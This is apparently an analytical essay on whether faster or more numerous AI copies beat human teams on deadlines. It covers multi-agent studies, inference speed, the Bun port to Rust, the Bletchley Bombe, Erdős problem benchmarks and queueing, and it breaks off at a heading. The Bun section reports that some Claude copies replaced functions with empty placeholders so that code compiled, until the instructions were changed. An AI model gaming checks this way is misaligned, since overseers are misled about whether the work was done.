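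People in the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort on average than people working alone, and team members shifted from classifying events towards the easier job of discarding irrelevant tweets. To find out whether teamwork made up for this, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of up to 18 people who had worked alone and scored each pool as if it were a team. Small pools generally beat real teams of the same size, but real teams of 16 or more scored 0.535 on average, against 0.348 for pools of that size. The pools found more of the events but also accumulated more wrong reports, whereas members of a real team could correct such reports.

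The comparison is a little unfair to the pools because nobody edited them, whereas a newspaper that had 16 people work separately would ask someone to go through their notes at the end. The experiment also had only four teams at each of the three largest sizes. It is still good evidence that a few dozen strangers can divide this kind of work within an hour and gain from working together. It is less of a test of Brooks's law, because members joined at or near the start and nobody had to stop working to teach a newcomer.

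The largest experimental teams also did about as well as the 18 to 32 volunteers who had mapped the real typhoon over twelve hours. However, the scoring favoured the experimental teams, so the comparison may overstate how much time they saved. The list of 49 events came from the experimental teams' own reports, so an event that only the volunteers had noticed would have counted as a mistake.

Crisis mapping involves a lot of work, but few of its steps have to wait for earlier ones. The research organisation Ought tried something closer to the opposite in relay programming, an experiment in its *Factored Cognition* project, which studies whether people can solve a hard problem in small pieces. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle that could be solved with a short computer program, then left notes for the next participant.

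Some pieces of work suited the relay well. One puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a participant could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Other puzzles seemed to need more understanding than anyone could acquire in a single turn, and some participants spent their turns tidying up the notes and setting out the next steps. These are impressions from people who followed the experiment, not measurements, so we can't tell from them how often a relay fails.

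They do point to the cost of handovers, which Brent's theorem leaves out. A relay doesn't shorten a chain, because only one person works at a time, and each handover makes it longer. If every participant spends three of the ten minutes reading notes, a 200-hour chain takes about 286 hours. Round-the-clock shifts are also a relay, but their turns last eight hours, so they lose a much smaller share of the time to handovers.

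### Do AI copies escape these limits?

Copies of an AI system avoid some of the delays that slow a human team. Nobody has to recruit them, and they don't need to sleep. A company can in principle have one copy read all the background material and then duplicate that copy, so that they all start with the same information. That would remove most of the teaching that took so much time when newcomers joined the team in the Brooks example.

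But the copies begin to learn different things as soon as they start on different parts of the job. An AI agent is a language model that acts in a series of steps and responds to the results. As Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a single agent has access to its whole history, but several agents have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it in the process.

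Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked independently and the system simply combined their results. In the other three, agents reported to a coordinator, exchanged messages as equals, or did both. The comparison covered 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. Every configuration had the same tools and instructions and a matched amount of computation.

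The results depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. On a planning game in which each move constrains the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Teams of equals did 9.2 percent better than a single agent at web browsing. Mistakes also spread more easily when nobody checked them. By Kim and colleagues' measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator.

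Brent's theorem can't explain the planning result, because in the theorem a useless extra worker does no harm. The matched computation helps explain it, since a team had to divide roughly the same amount of thinking that a single agent had to itself, and use some of it on messages. That is a fair way to measure the effect of coordination, but someone with a deadline would add copies to get more total thinking done in time. The percentages also measure how well the agents did the tasks, not how soon they finished. It is reasonable to infer that extra copies do little to help with a long chain of dependent steps, but not that they would make every such job 70 percent worse.

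Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict when teams help. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, but it accounted for only about 37 percent of the variation in performance. In the model, adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent already got more than 45 percent of a task right. If that pattern holds, adding agents will help less often as AI models improve.

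In a newer experiment with a much wider range of team sizes, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), teams of 1 to 32 agents were given eight web programming tasks, such as an online shop and a library system. The number of tokens per agent, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose. Wu and colleagues treat eight as roughly the most efficient size.

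This is weaker evidence for an ideal team size than it may appear. Larger teams always used more tokens in total, so a single agent used the fewest. The average per agent can fall simply because more agents share some fixed overhead. This part of the study also didn't measure how long the teams took, which determines whether they would meet a deadline.

Wu and colleagues then tried a more orderly arrangement, with specialised agents communicating mostly through a coordinator. It produced work of competitive quality with a comparable number of tokens, but took longer than the systems they compared it with. They didn't isolate the cause, but an obvious possibility is that the coordinator had to deal with the agents one at a time.

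Adding copies doesn't shorten the longest chain of steps, whether the copies are people or machines. Liu and colleagues argue that something similar is true inside a single AI system. A standard language model does a fixed number of consecutive steps for each token it produces, however many calculations it does in parallel. It can only follow a longer chain by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, which takes time. They argue that progress on inherently serial problems therefore requires more consecutive steps, not just more parallel hardware.

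The 19 copies finished the 200-hour chain in time because each was ten times as fast as a person. That speed also meant few copies were needed, so only 171 pairs might have to talk to each other. If each pair needs a conversation that would take two people ten minutes, and the copies also talk ten times as fast, they can hold all 171 conversations in the first 19 minutes and still finish the job with six minutes to spare.

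## How fast and how numerous are AI systems beside human analysts?

The 72-hour job was possible because the thinker was assumed to be ten times as fast as a person. The measured speed of real AI systems relative to people differs greatly between reading a text, writing one and finishing a piece of work, so no single figure can replace that assumption.

### Reading

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* gives a range of 175 to 300 for most adults. The fastest confirmed speed at which readers still understood the text is no more than about 800 words a minute, in a laboratory where the words appeared one at a time in the same spot so that readers didn't have to move their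 eyes.

Suppose an analyst has to read an archive of 100 million words. At 240 words a minute, she needs about 6,940 hours. At six hours a day, that is about 1,160 days, or roughly five years of work. Even at 800 words a minute, she would need almost 350 days.

A language model can read text much faster than it can write it. The whole input is there from the start, so the model can process its tokens in parallel (Erdil 2025, *Inference economics of language models*). In the software project described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026), copies of Anthropic's model Claude took in 5.9 billion tokens of new input over 11 days, or about 6,200 tokens a second for all the copies together.

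100 million English words make about 133 million tokens, by a common rule of thumb. At the project's rate, the copies would read the archive in just under six hours, about as long as 1,160 analysts would take if each read a different part. The project cost around $165,000, or $28 per million tokens of new input. At that price, reading the archive would cost less than $4,000.

These figures measure how much text went in, not how much of it a model would notice, and the copies were mostly working on program code. An issue of the newsletter The Batch, *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* (2026), lists an input limit of one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the archive would need at least 134 separate loads. A copy given one load would have as little information about the others as each of the newspaper's 94 readers had about the pages the other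 readers were given.

A model can be slower than a person on a short text. The newsletter reports a 108-second wait before the first token of Fable's answer, probably because the model reasons before it replies. An average person reads about 430 words in that time.

### Writing

Erdil calculates that a provider could sensibly offer DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can download, at 116 tokens a second for each user. That is about 5,200 English words a minute, or 87 times as fast as someone typing 60 words a minute without pausing. Other languages can be slower. *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out that writing time is proportional to the number of tokens, so a language that needs four times as many tokens for the same content takes four times as long.

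There is a limit to how fast a single copy of a model can run, because it writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. Adding chips can speed up a long answer only by reducing the time each token takes, and further chips soon stop helping.

At each step, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. If more chips share the parameters, each has less to read. But the chips must also exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and these exchanges take longer when more chips take part. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, one step of Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, takes *N* chips about

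0.64(√*N* − 1) + 42.4/*N* milliseconds.

The first term is the communication time. The model has 80 layers with four exchanges in each, and every exchange takes 2(√*N* − 1) microseconds because it involves about √*N* chips passing results around a ring. The second term is the time to read the parameters, which would take a single chip 42.4 milliseconds. The model generates about 89 tokens a second with 4 chips and reaches its maximum of about 234 with 26. With 100 chips it slows to about 162, because the extra chips add more communication time than they save in reading.

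Even this maximum speed is rarely worth paying for. The chips can read the parameters once to produce the next token for many users, which makes each token cheaper but slows everyone down. In Erdil's full model, DeepSeek-V3 reaches a top speed of 215 tokens a second when 14 Nvidia H100 chips serve a single request. At his rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a million tokens would cost about $36. If 54 chips serve 247 requests together, each user gets 116 tokens a second and a million tokens cost $1.10, so serving a single request is not quite twice as fast but costs about 33 times as much per token.

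This gives providers a strong reason to run many copies at a moderate speed. Each chip produces about 530 tokens a second in the cheaper arrangement, compared with 15 in the faster one. Running many copies is much better value for someone with a fixed budget and work that divides easily, but someone with a long chain of steps may still have to pay for speed.

Erdil's figures are theoretical predictions for chips and models that are no longer the newest, although he checked them against speeds that providers offered. He found that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by only about 25 percent at the same cost per token. Groq's specialised chips were two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia service. Providers can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, which can halve the waiting time. As a rough rule, a model with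 four times as many parameters generates text half as fast.

A model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. At 116 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take almost a minute and a half. A model's serial speed on a task therefore depends on how much it has to write as well as how fast, and a model that needs a hundred times as many words as a person is no faster than the typist.

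### Copies

Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (September 2026) that, according to Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August. Agents can work at any hour, and keeping 30,000 desks occupied day and night would take 126,000 people working 40-hour weeks.

The agents are not equivalent to 126,000 researchers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the 30,000 agents on that platform made all of those decisions, and the total was close to a billion, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds, which is not a superhuman pace. Agents presumably spend much of their time waiting for programs to run. Anthropic also said that Claude was not working fully autonomously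 in any area it measured, and the agents work on many separate jobs rather than as one team with a common deadline.

Other companies work similarly, though perhaps on a different scale. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once.

More code doesn't mean proportionately more research. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, concludes that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree. Coding is only part of the job, and people still have to review the results. The Decoder describes this review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

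### Human teams that kept up

If agents write so quickly, we might expect them to win any race they can finish. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested this in two security competitions in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results. In each challenge, teams had to find and exploit a weakness in a system to get a hidden string of characters.

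The first competition, AI vs. Humans, set 20 challenges over 48 hours. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, and most of the seven did better than most of the human teams. But ties were broken by speed, and the best agent ranked only 20th. The top human teams worked about as fast as the agents, which surprised Petrov and Volkov. When they asked the players how they had done it, the players said they had years of experience and already knew the standard techniques for such problems.

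An experienced player can skip most of the steps that a beginner would try, like the clerk who added up a million numbers with one multiplication, so an agent that takes each step faster doesn't necessarily finish first. The comparison favours people in that it sets a handful of agents against the fastest of 152 human teams that solved anything. But it also favours the agents, because the organisers chose challenges that an agent could work on locally and aimed for a difficulty at which their own agent would solve about half.

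The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder for the agents. The best one solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th out of more than 8,000 registered teams. About two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with an external machine, which Palisade's own agents were not designed to do, so more speed would not have helped them on those.

The recorded times also leave out the work of building the agents and the human players' years of practice. The team behind the best agent had spent about 500 hours designing it, while another team spent 17 hours designing an agent that solved 19 of the first 20 challenges. Such preparation matters to someone with a deadline only if it has to happen after the clock starts.

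### What a time horizon measures

AI systems have improved a great deal since those competitions. The best-known measure of this improvement is METR's time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how fast the model works. Petrov and Volkov used the same method on Cyber Apocalypse and got a horizon of about one hour, and they cite a METR finding of about one hour for software engineering in early 2025.

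METR later found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes this result by saying that the model "could work for" at least 16 hours, but the figure doesn't measure how long the model keeps going. Two models could have the same time horizon even if one finished such a task in 20 minutes and the other took two days.

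The 16 hours is a lower limit, because METR said the model was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Someone with a deadline could try to make up for the 50 percent success rate by running several copies at once. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, four copies have a 94 percent chance of at least one success, though somebody must then recognise which copy succeeded. But the model might equally well succeed every time on half the tasks and never on the other half, in which case extra copies add nothing.

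The rise from about one hour to at least 16 suggests that a newer agent would solve many of the challenges that the agents of 2025 could not. This matters to the dedicated-analyst argument because speed doesn't help a system that cannot do the task. The rise doesn't show whether the agent would be faster than the best human teams on challenges that both can solve. For that we need cases in which someone recorded how long the work took.

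### Half a million lines in eleven days

In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine agents a problem in AI safety and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. If the agents worked in parallel without a break, they needed less than four days. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents used ten times as many hours to close about four times as much of the gap. The last part of a gap may be harder to close than the first, and the comparison doesn't show what the researchers could have done with 800 hours.

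The best-documented case is the port of Bun, the source of the reading speed given earlier. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. Its 535,496 lines of code were written in the programming language Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move them to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Copies of Claude did this between 3 and 14 May 2026, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have taken about a year. He says they would never have started, because Bun could not go a year without other improvements.

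Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and his figure for the engineers is only an estimate. But he describes the work in unusual detail, including what went wrong. He spent about three hours with Claude on rules for translating one language into the other, tried them on three files, and then started the copies on all 1,448. Within two minutes they were interfering with each other's unfinished changes. He banned the commands that caused this and split the work among four groups of 16 copies. After one copy wrote a piece of code, two others reviewed it and a fourth made the corrections. At their peak the copies wrote 1,300 lines a minute, though none of that code worked yet.

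The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the writing took about two days. The copies then spent roughly another 12 hours fixing about 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling. Some replaced functions with empty placeholders instead of fixing them, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. Most of the remaining time went on making the program pass its tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports.

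The 11 days therefore already include a lot of rework. The port was quick mainly because so many copies worked on it day and night. If 64 copies ran throughout, they worked almost 16,900 hours in total, while three engineers working 2,000 hours a year would have taken 6,000, so an hour of one copy's work replaced about 21 minutes of an engineer's. The average number running was probably lower, since 64 was the peak, but it would have had to be below 23 for a copy to match an engineer hour for hour. Together the copies wrote about 730 tokens a second, or roughly 11 each if all 64 were running, which is a small fraction of the speeds that Erdil calculates for other models.

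Bun also suited this approach unusually well. The copies could translate its files at the same time, and its existing tests contained more than a million checks that worked in either language. An analyst reading an archive can't run tests like these to find out which of her conclusions are wrong.

Work continued after 14 May, and by 8 July the team had fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced and acted on the findings of 11 rounds of security review. Anthropic's coding tool had used the new version of Bun since 17 June. But on 19 July, the programmer Willison (2026) found that it still had no official release outside its preview channel.

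Sumner estimated that the port would take engineers a year, and how much faster the AI was depends on when its port counts as finished. It was about 33 times as fast if the port was finished when it passed its tests, and about eight times as fast if it was finished when Anthropic began using it in a product, after 45 days. If the port is finished only once it is officially released, the AI was less than five times as fast, because there was still no release after 77 days. The engineers' version might also have needed repairs after the year, however. Someone who needed the new code by the end of May would have had a program that passed every test, but would still have had to decide whether to trust it.

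## Which searches become possible in time?

Extra copies help more with searches than with most jobs. In a search, an analyst has many candidates, such as contracts, chemical compounds or possible keys to a cipher, and wants the few that meet some condition. If she can judge each one without knowing the results for the others, as with the ministry's contracts, a bigger team nearly always finishes sooner.

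Let *N* be the number of candidates, *t* the hours it takes to judge one, and *H* the hours each member of the team can work before the deadline. The total work is *Nt* hours, so the team needs at least *Nt*/*H* members.

Suppose there are ten million candidates, a person needs 15 minutes to judge each one, and the result is due in 30 days. The total work is 2.5 million hours. An analyst who works eight hours every day has 240 hours, so the job needs about 10,400 analysts. A copy of an AI system that judges fifty times faster needs 18 seconds per candidate. If it never stops, it has 720 hours, so 70 copies are enough. Governments hire more than 10,400 people to take a census, but they have years to prepare.

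A smaller team may still succeed, depending on the question. A thousand analysts would get through 960,000 candidates, or 9.6 percent. If only one candidate is right, that is their chance of finding it. If twenty are right and any of them will do, their chance of finding at least one is about 87 percent. But if they find nothing, the analysts, like the newspaper's five reporters, cannot report that there is nothing to find, because they have not checked every candidate.

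The calculation also assumes that the copies judge as well as the analysts. If they wrongly flagged one candidate in a thousand, they would raise about 10,000 false alarms. With twenty genuine finds, only one flag in 500 would be right. Checking all the flags at 15 minutes each would keep 11 analysts busy all month.

### When each choice doubles the search

In many searches the candidates are combinations, and their number grows very quickly as options are added. An official deciding which of 23 projects to fund has about 8.4 million possible plans. A 24th project doubles that number, because she can add it to each existing plan or leave it out.

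If a team's throughput rises by a factor of *G*, it can handle log<sub>2</sub> *G* more yes-or-no choices in the same time. As in the search for proofs, a millionfold gain adds only about 20 choices. An office that could compare every plan for 23 projects could then do so for 43, and would need to be another 128 times as fast to do so for 50.

Pruning the search, which means discarding candidates without judging each one in full, often helps more. Suppose the official builds her plans one project at a time, and after each choice a quick test rules out a quarter of the partial plans, perhaps because they already exceed the budget. The number of plans then grows by a factor of 1.5 per project instead of 2. For 43 projects, about 37 million complete plans survive, compared with 8.8 trillion without pruning. Including the tests on partial plans, she runs only about 150 million tests. A millionfold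 gain in speed would now let her consider 34 more projects instead of 20, because each new project adds less work. The number of plans still grows exponentially, so pruning raises the number of projects she can handle but doesn't remove the limit.

People can prune a search without a machine. If the analysts in the first example glance at each of the ten million candidates for ten seconds and fully read only the most promising 2 percent, the total work falls from 2.5 million hours to about 78,000, and the number of analysts needed falls from 10,400 to 325. However, they will sometimes discard a good candidate after a glance.

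### The Bombe

The codebreakers at Bletchley Park in wartime Britain had a search with a daily deadline. The German armed forces enciphered their messages on the Enigma machine. When an operator pressed a key, a current passed through a plugboard and three rotors, returned by another path and lit up a different letter. The rotors moved at every keystroke, so the same letter came out differently each time. Anyone with a second machine in the same starting state could type in the cipher text and read the message.

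Carter counts the possible Enigma settings in *The Turing Bombe*. The operator could choose and order three of five rotors in 60 ways, start them in 17,576 positions, and connect ten pairs of letters on the plugboard in about 150 trillion ways. Multiplying these gives roughly 1.58 × 10<sup>20</sup> settings.

Each radio network had its own key, and according to a Bletchley Park exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, the Germans reset the keys at midnight. If the codebreakers found a key after midnight, they could still read the previous day's messages, but the news in them was old and they had to start the search for the next key from scratch.

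Codebreakers sometimes succeeded without machines. According to *The History of Hut 6*, an official record of the section that attacked German army and air force keys, the section regularly broke its main key, Red, by hand in 1940, before the first Bombe arrived. It exploited the careless habits of German operators, so its success depended on the operators staying careless.

Alan Turing's method began with a crib, a stretch of German that the codebreakers expected the message to contain. A weather report, for example, might well include WETTERVORHERSAGE, the German for "weather forecast". They lined the crib up with the cipher text and noted which letters stood opposite each other. In Carter's example, these pairs form a loop that links S to A, A to X, X to V, and V back to S.

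Suppose the rotors are in a certain position and the plugboard connects S to K. The wiring of the rotors then determines which letter the plugboard connects to A. That determines the partner of X, then the partner of V, and finally the partner of S again. If that last partner is K, the guess is consistent. If it is F, the guess is wrong, because the plugboard can't connect S to both K and F.

This reasoning never requires a guess about the whole plugboard, so its 150 trillion arrangements don't have to be searched. The search only has to cover the 60 × 17,576, or 1,054,560, combinations of rotor order and position.

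Each combination still had 26 possible partners for S, and Carter says trying them one after another would have taken too long to be of much use. Turing's solution was to feed each wrong result back in as the next guess, which an electrical circuit can do almost instantly. When the rotors were in the wrong position, the current usually spread to all 26 wires, and the Bombe moved on. If the current reached fewer wires, the machine stopped so an operator could note the position.

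Turing's first version needed a crib with at least three loops, and few messages supplied one. The mathematician Gordon Welchman noticed that he could draw more conclusions from each guess, because if the plugboard connects S to K, it also connects K to S. With his extra wiring, a single loop was often enough, and the machine stopped less often at wrong positions.

A Bombe could test three rotor orders at once, and according to Carter, a run through all their positions took about 18 minutes. One machine therefore needed 20 runs, or about six hours, to test all 60 orders. In *Bombe Speed*, Jackson gives a minimum of 10.4 minutes for a run without stops, but adds that setup could take as long as half an hour. If every run needed half an hour of setup, the total would rise to about 16 hours.

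Narrowing the search with a crib helped far more than the Bombe's speed did. Suppose a clerk could test one rotor position per minute, which is generous. A Bombe tested about 2,900 per minute, as many as 2,900 clerks. Without the crib, though, even 200 Bombes would have needed about 500 million years to try every setting at that rate. With the crib but no Bombe, about 2,200 clerks working in three shifts could have tested all the combinations for one key in a day. Bletchley Park still needed both, because it had many keys to find and far fewer than 2,200 clerks to spare.

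People still did everything that required judgement. They found the cribs, lined them up, drew the diagrams of linked letters and wired the machine to match. A typical diagram produced about four false stops for each rotor order, or about 240 for all 60 orders. Operators checked every stop on a smaller device and rejected it if, for example, it connected both A and V to G. They then worked out the remaining plugboard connections and the rest of the key.

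Knowing German habits also shortened the search. According to a wartime operating report on the website Codes and Ciphers, German key-setters avoided putting a rotor in the same place on two successive days. If the codebreakers knew the previous day's order, they could rule out 28 of the 60 possible orders, and one machine could finish in 11 runs instead of 20. The Germans could make the search harder just as easily, and in 1942 their army began changing the rotor order three times a day.

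The section also recorded idle time. Every Bombe station sent in a daily sheet, and the analysts counted delays of more than half an hour before an operator cleared a finished job from its machine. *The History of Hut 6* attributes much of the later improvement to better communication between sections.

### Could the analysts write a program?

Defenders of the dedicated-analyst argument can fairly cite the Bombe as support. A human team met a daily deadline with a purpose-built machine that did no thinking and, as Carter points out, wasn't even a computer. On this view, it is silly to imagine 10,400 analysts judging ten million candidates by hand, because any competent team would write some software.

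Whenever a program can judge a candidate, the search doesn't need an AI system. If each check takes a hundredth of a second, one computer can get through ten million candidates in 28 hours. An AI system might write the program sooner than people would, which could matter if the deadline is very close. But the speed of the search itself would be evidence only that computers are fast.

When each candidate needs judgement that people can't spell out as rules for a program, ordinary software can only narrow the search. An auditor may have to decide whether a price is suspiciously high for the work a contract describes, or whether two accounts of a meeting contradict each other. People who are good at this often can't say exactly how they decide. A text filter that kept 2 percent of the ten million candidates would leave 50,000 hours of reading, which 209 analysts could do in the month. The filter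 would also miss whatever its author had not thought of, like the cousin's second holding company.

This kind of search tests whether faster thinking makes a difference. If the candidates that pass the filter need judgement, and there are too many for the available people to assess in time, then a system that judges them well and quickly does something the team could not. If ordinary software could have judged them, the team should have used it instead of reading the candidates themselves.

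In other searches, a program can check a finished answer but cannot judge which attempts are worth making. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language designed for the purpose. But there are far too many possible proofs to try them all, so whoever is searching has to judge at each step which idea to pursue.

### Sixty-eight open problems

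Most reports of AI systems solving open problems omit how often the systems failed. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and try to correct the problem.

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures from it that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially hard and interesting. Five AI models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with no human help. An attempt ended when the model had proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours.

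A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. One took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Astra's other attempts all reached the spending limit before they ran out of time.

The research organisation behind the benchmark also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems:

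| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

On 56 of the remaining problems, Astra made 172 attempts and failed every time. If each attempt had even a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would be only about 3 percent. So the model could reliably solve two problems, three were at the edge of its ability, and most were probably well beyond it. Running extra copies of the model helps only with problems at the edge of its ability.

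The costs fit this pattern. At $300 each, 68 attempts cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 and produced five solutions, so roughly eleven times as much money bought two and a half times as many solutions.

More computation also doesn't explain why Astra did better than the other models. Astra cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the older model could generate about twice as many tokens for $300, but it solved nothing. Astra was presumably better at choosing what to try, or at turning an idea into a proof that Lean would accept. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that found a correct argument but failed to write it in Lean scored nothing.

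Having more to read did not help much either. The models had an offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers, which would take a person about four years of full-time work to look through at one minute per paper. But Adamczewski and Bloom report that on a separate set of open conjectures, agents solved the same number with or without access to the library.

Problem 1 shows why a program could not have just tried every possibility. Erdős asked about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. A computer can test any particular set, but no number of tests could prove a claim about sets of every size. A disproof has to show that the largest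 number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and Astra found a way to construct sets for which this is true.

Erdős raised that question in 1931, and mathematicians had improved the known limits without settling it. Those 95 years can't be compared directly with Astra's 27 hours, because nobody knows how many hours people spent on the problem, and no human team worked on the 68 conjectures under the same limits. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. They describe Astra's argument for problem 74 as elementary. A dedicated mathematician might have found it, perhaps within a week, if she had known to work on this problem.

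Someone who needs one particular problem solved has worse odds. Based on the official run, giving Astra $300 and three days to work on one of these 68 conjectures has about a 3 percent chance of producing a solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

They soon became more common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. That is a lot of progress in under three months on problems chosen for their difficulty. But the list counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. It also omits failed attempts and their cost, so it doesn't show a success rate.

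The choice of problems affects the rate too. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 statements drawn from Erdős problems and settled nine, or about 2.5 percent. The 353 were those that volunteers had already written in Lean, and they included weaker variants and parts of problems. Comparing that rate with Astra's similar 3 percent therefore reveals little about which system was better.

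### Flaws in software

Some searches in software security can be programmed, and others need judgement. Fuzzing is a technique in which a computer feeds a program enormous numbers of odd inputs and waits for it to crash. Recognising a crash takes no judgement, so ordinary software has done this well for years. But a program that shows one customer another customer's bank statement may never crash, and a reader has to know what the program was supposed to do to see that something is wrong.

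Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rising From the Ashes* that many good defensive ideas have gone unused because they take too much human effort or need experts who are in short supply. Some also have deadlines that people can't meet. For example, a system that repairs itself during an attack has to do so before the attack takes effect. The researchers expect AI agents to help because an agent can examine a large body of code without tiring, and its owner can run copies of it on many systems at once. They also think recent models could bring another leap in finding flaws. Their argument is mostly about what agents could do, so it gives a reason to expect that more searches will become feasible in time, but it doesn't establish how many of the flaws agents will find.

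Extra capacity might matter when a search has to cover combinations, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to judge each one. That is 2,500 hours of work, which 11 reviewers could finish in a month, working 240 hours each. But some flaws appear only when two functions interact, and there are almost 50 million pairs. At 15 minutes per pair, checking them all in the same month would take about 52,000 reviewers, or roughly 350 copies that work fifty times faster and never stop.

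The reviewers could instead check only the pairs that exchange data directly. If each function exchanges data with ten others, there are 50,000 such pairs, which 53 reviewers can check in a month. That would be a sensible use of the month, but they would miss any flaw in which two functions affect each other by a route nobody had thought to include.

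## What changes when data arrive faster than people can read them?

A team that is too small will finish searching a program for flaws late, because the number of candidates is fixed, but it will never finish with reports that keep arriving faster than it can handle them. The arrival rate is the number of reports that come in each hour, the service rate is the number one analyst can handle in an hour, and the backlog is the number still waiting.

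Suppose an emergency control room receives 600 reports an hour. An analyst who spends five minutes on each can read 12 an hour, so forty analysts can read 480, and the backlog grows by 120 every hour. After a day, 2,880 reports are waiting, and a new one waits six hours for its turn.

Fifty analysts could read exactly 600 reports an hour, but they would keep up only if the reports arrived at perfectly even intervals. During lulls some analysts have nothing to read, and they can't save that time for the next rush, so the backlog tends to grow. The control room therefore needs more than 50 analysts. In a standard model of queues, where reports arrive at random and reading times vary around five minutes, the average wait is about four minutes with 51 analysts and under half a minute with 55. To keep 51 analysts at their desks at all hours, the control room has to employ about 215.

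Sudden surges are harder to deal with. If λ reports arrive per hour and *c* analysts each read μ per hour, a backlog of *B* reports takes *B*/(*c*μ − λ) hours to clear. Suppose a dam fails and 3,000 extra reports arrive at once:

| Analysts | Reports they read per hour | Time to clear the extra 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 480 | never |
| 50 | 600 | never |
| 51 | 612 | 250 hours |
| 55 | 660 | 50 hours |
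| 60 | 720 | 25 hours |
| 100 | 1,200 | 5 hours |

A team of 51 analysts keeps up well on an ordinary day but needs more than ten days to clear the backlog from the dam. Two copies of an AI system, each reading fifty times as fast as an analyst, would clear it in five hours.

A stream also makes it rather strange to argue that a dedicated analyst could do the work in principle. A single analyst who never sleeps and has unlimited time would reach the last report of the first day on day 50, and the last report of the first year in year 50. She would eventually read any given report, but her backlog would grow every hour. Unlimited time would never let her finish, whereas it would have let one reporter finish the job in the contracts example.

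### Comparing reports with one another

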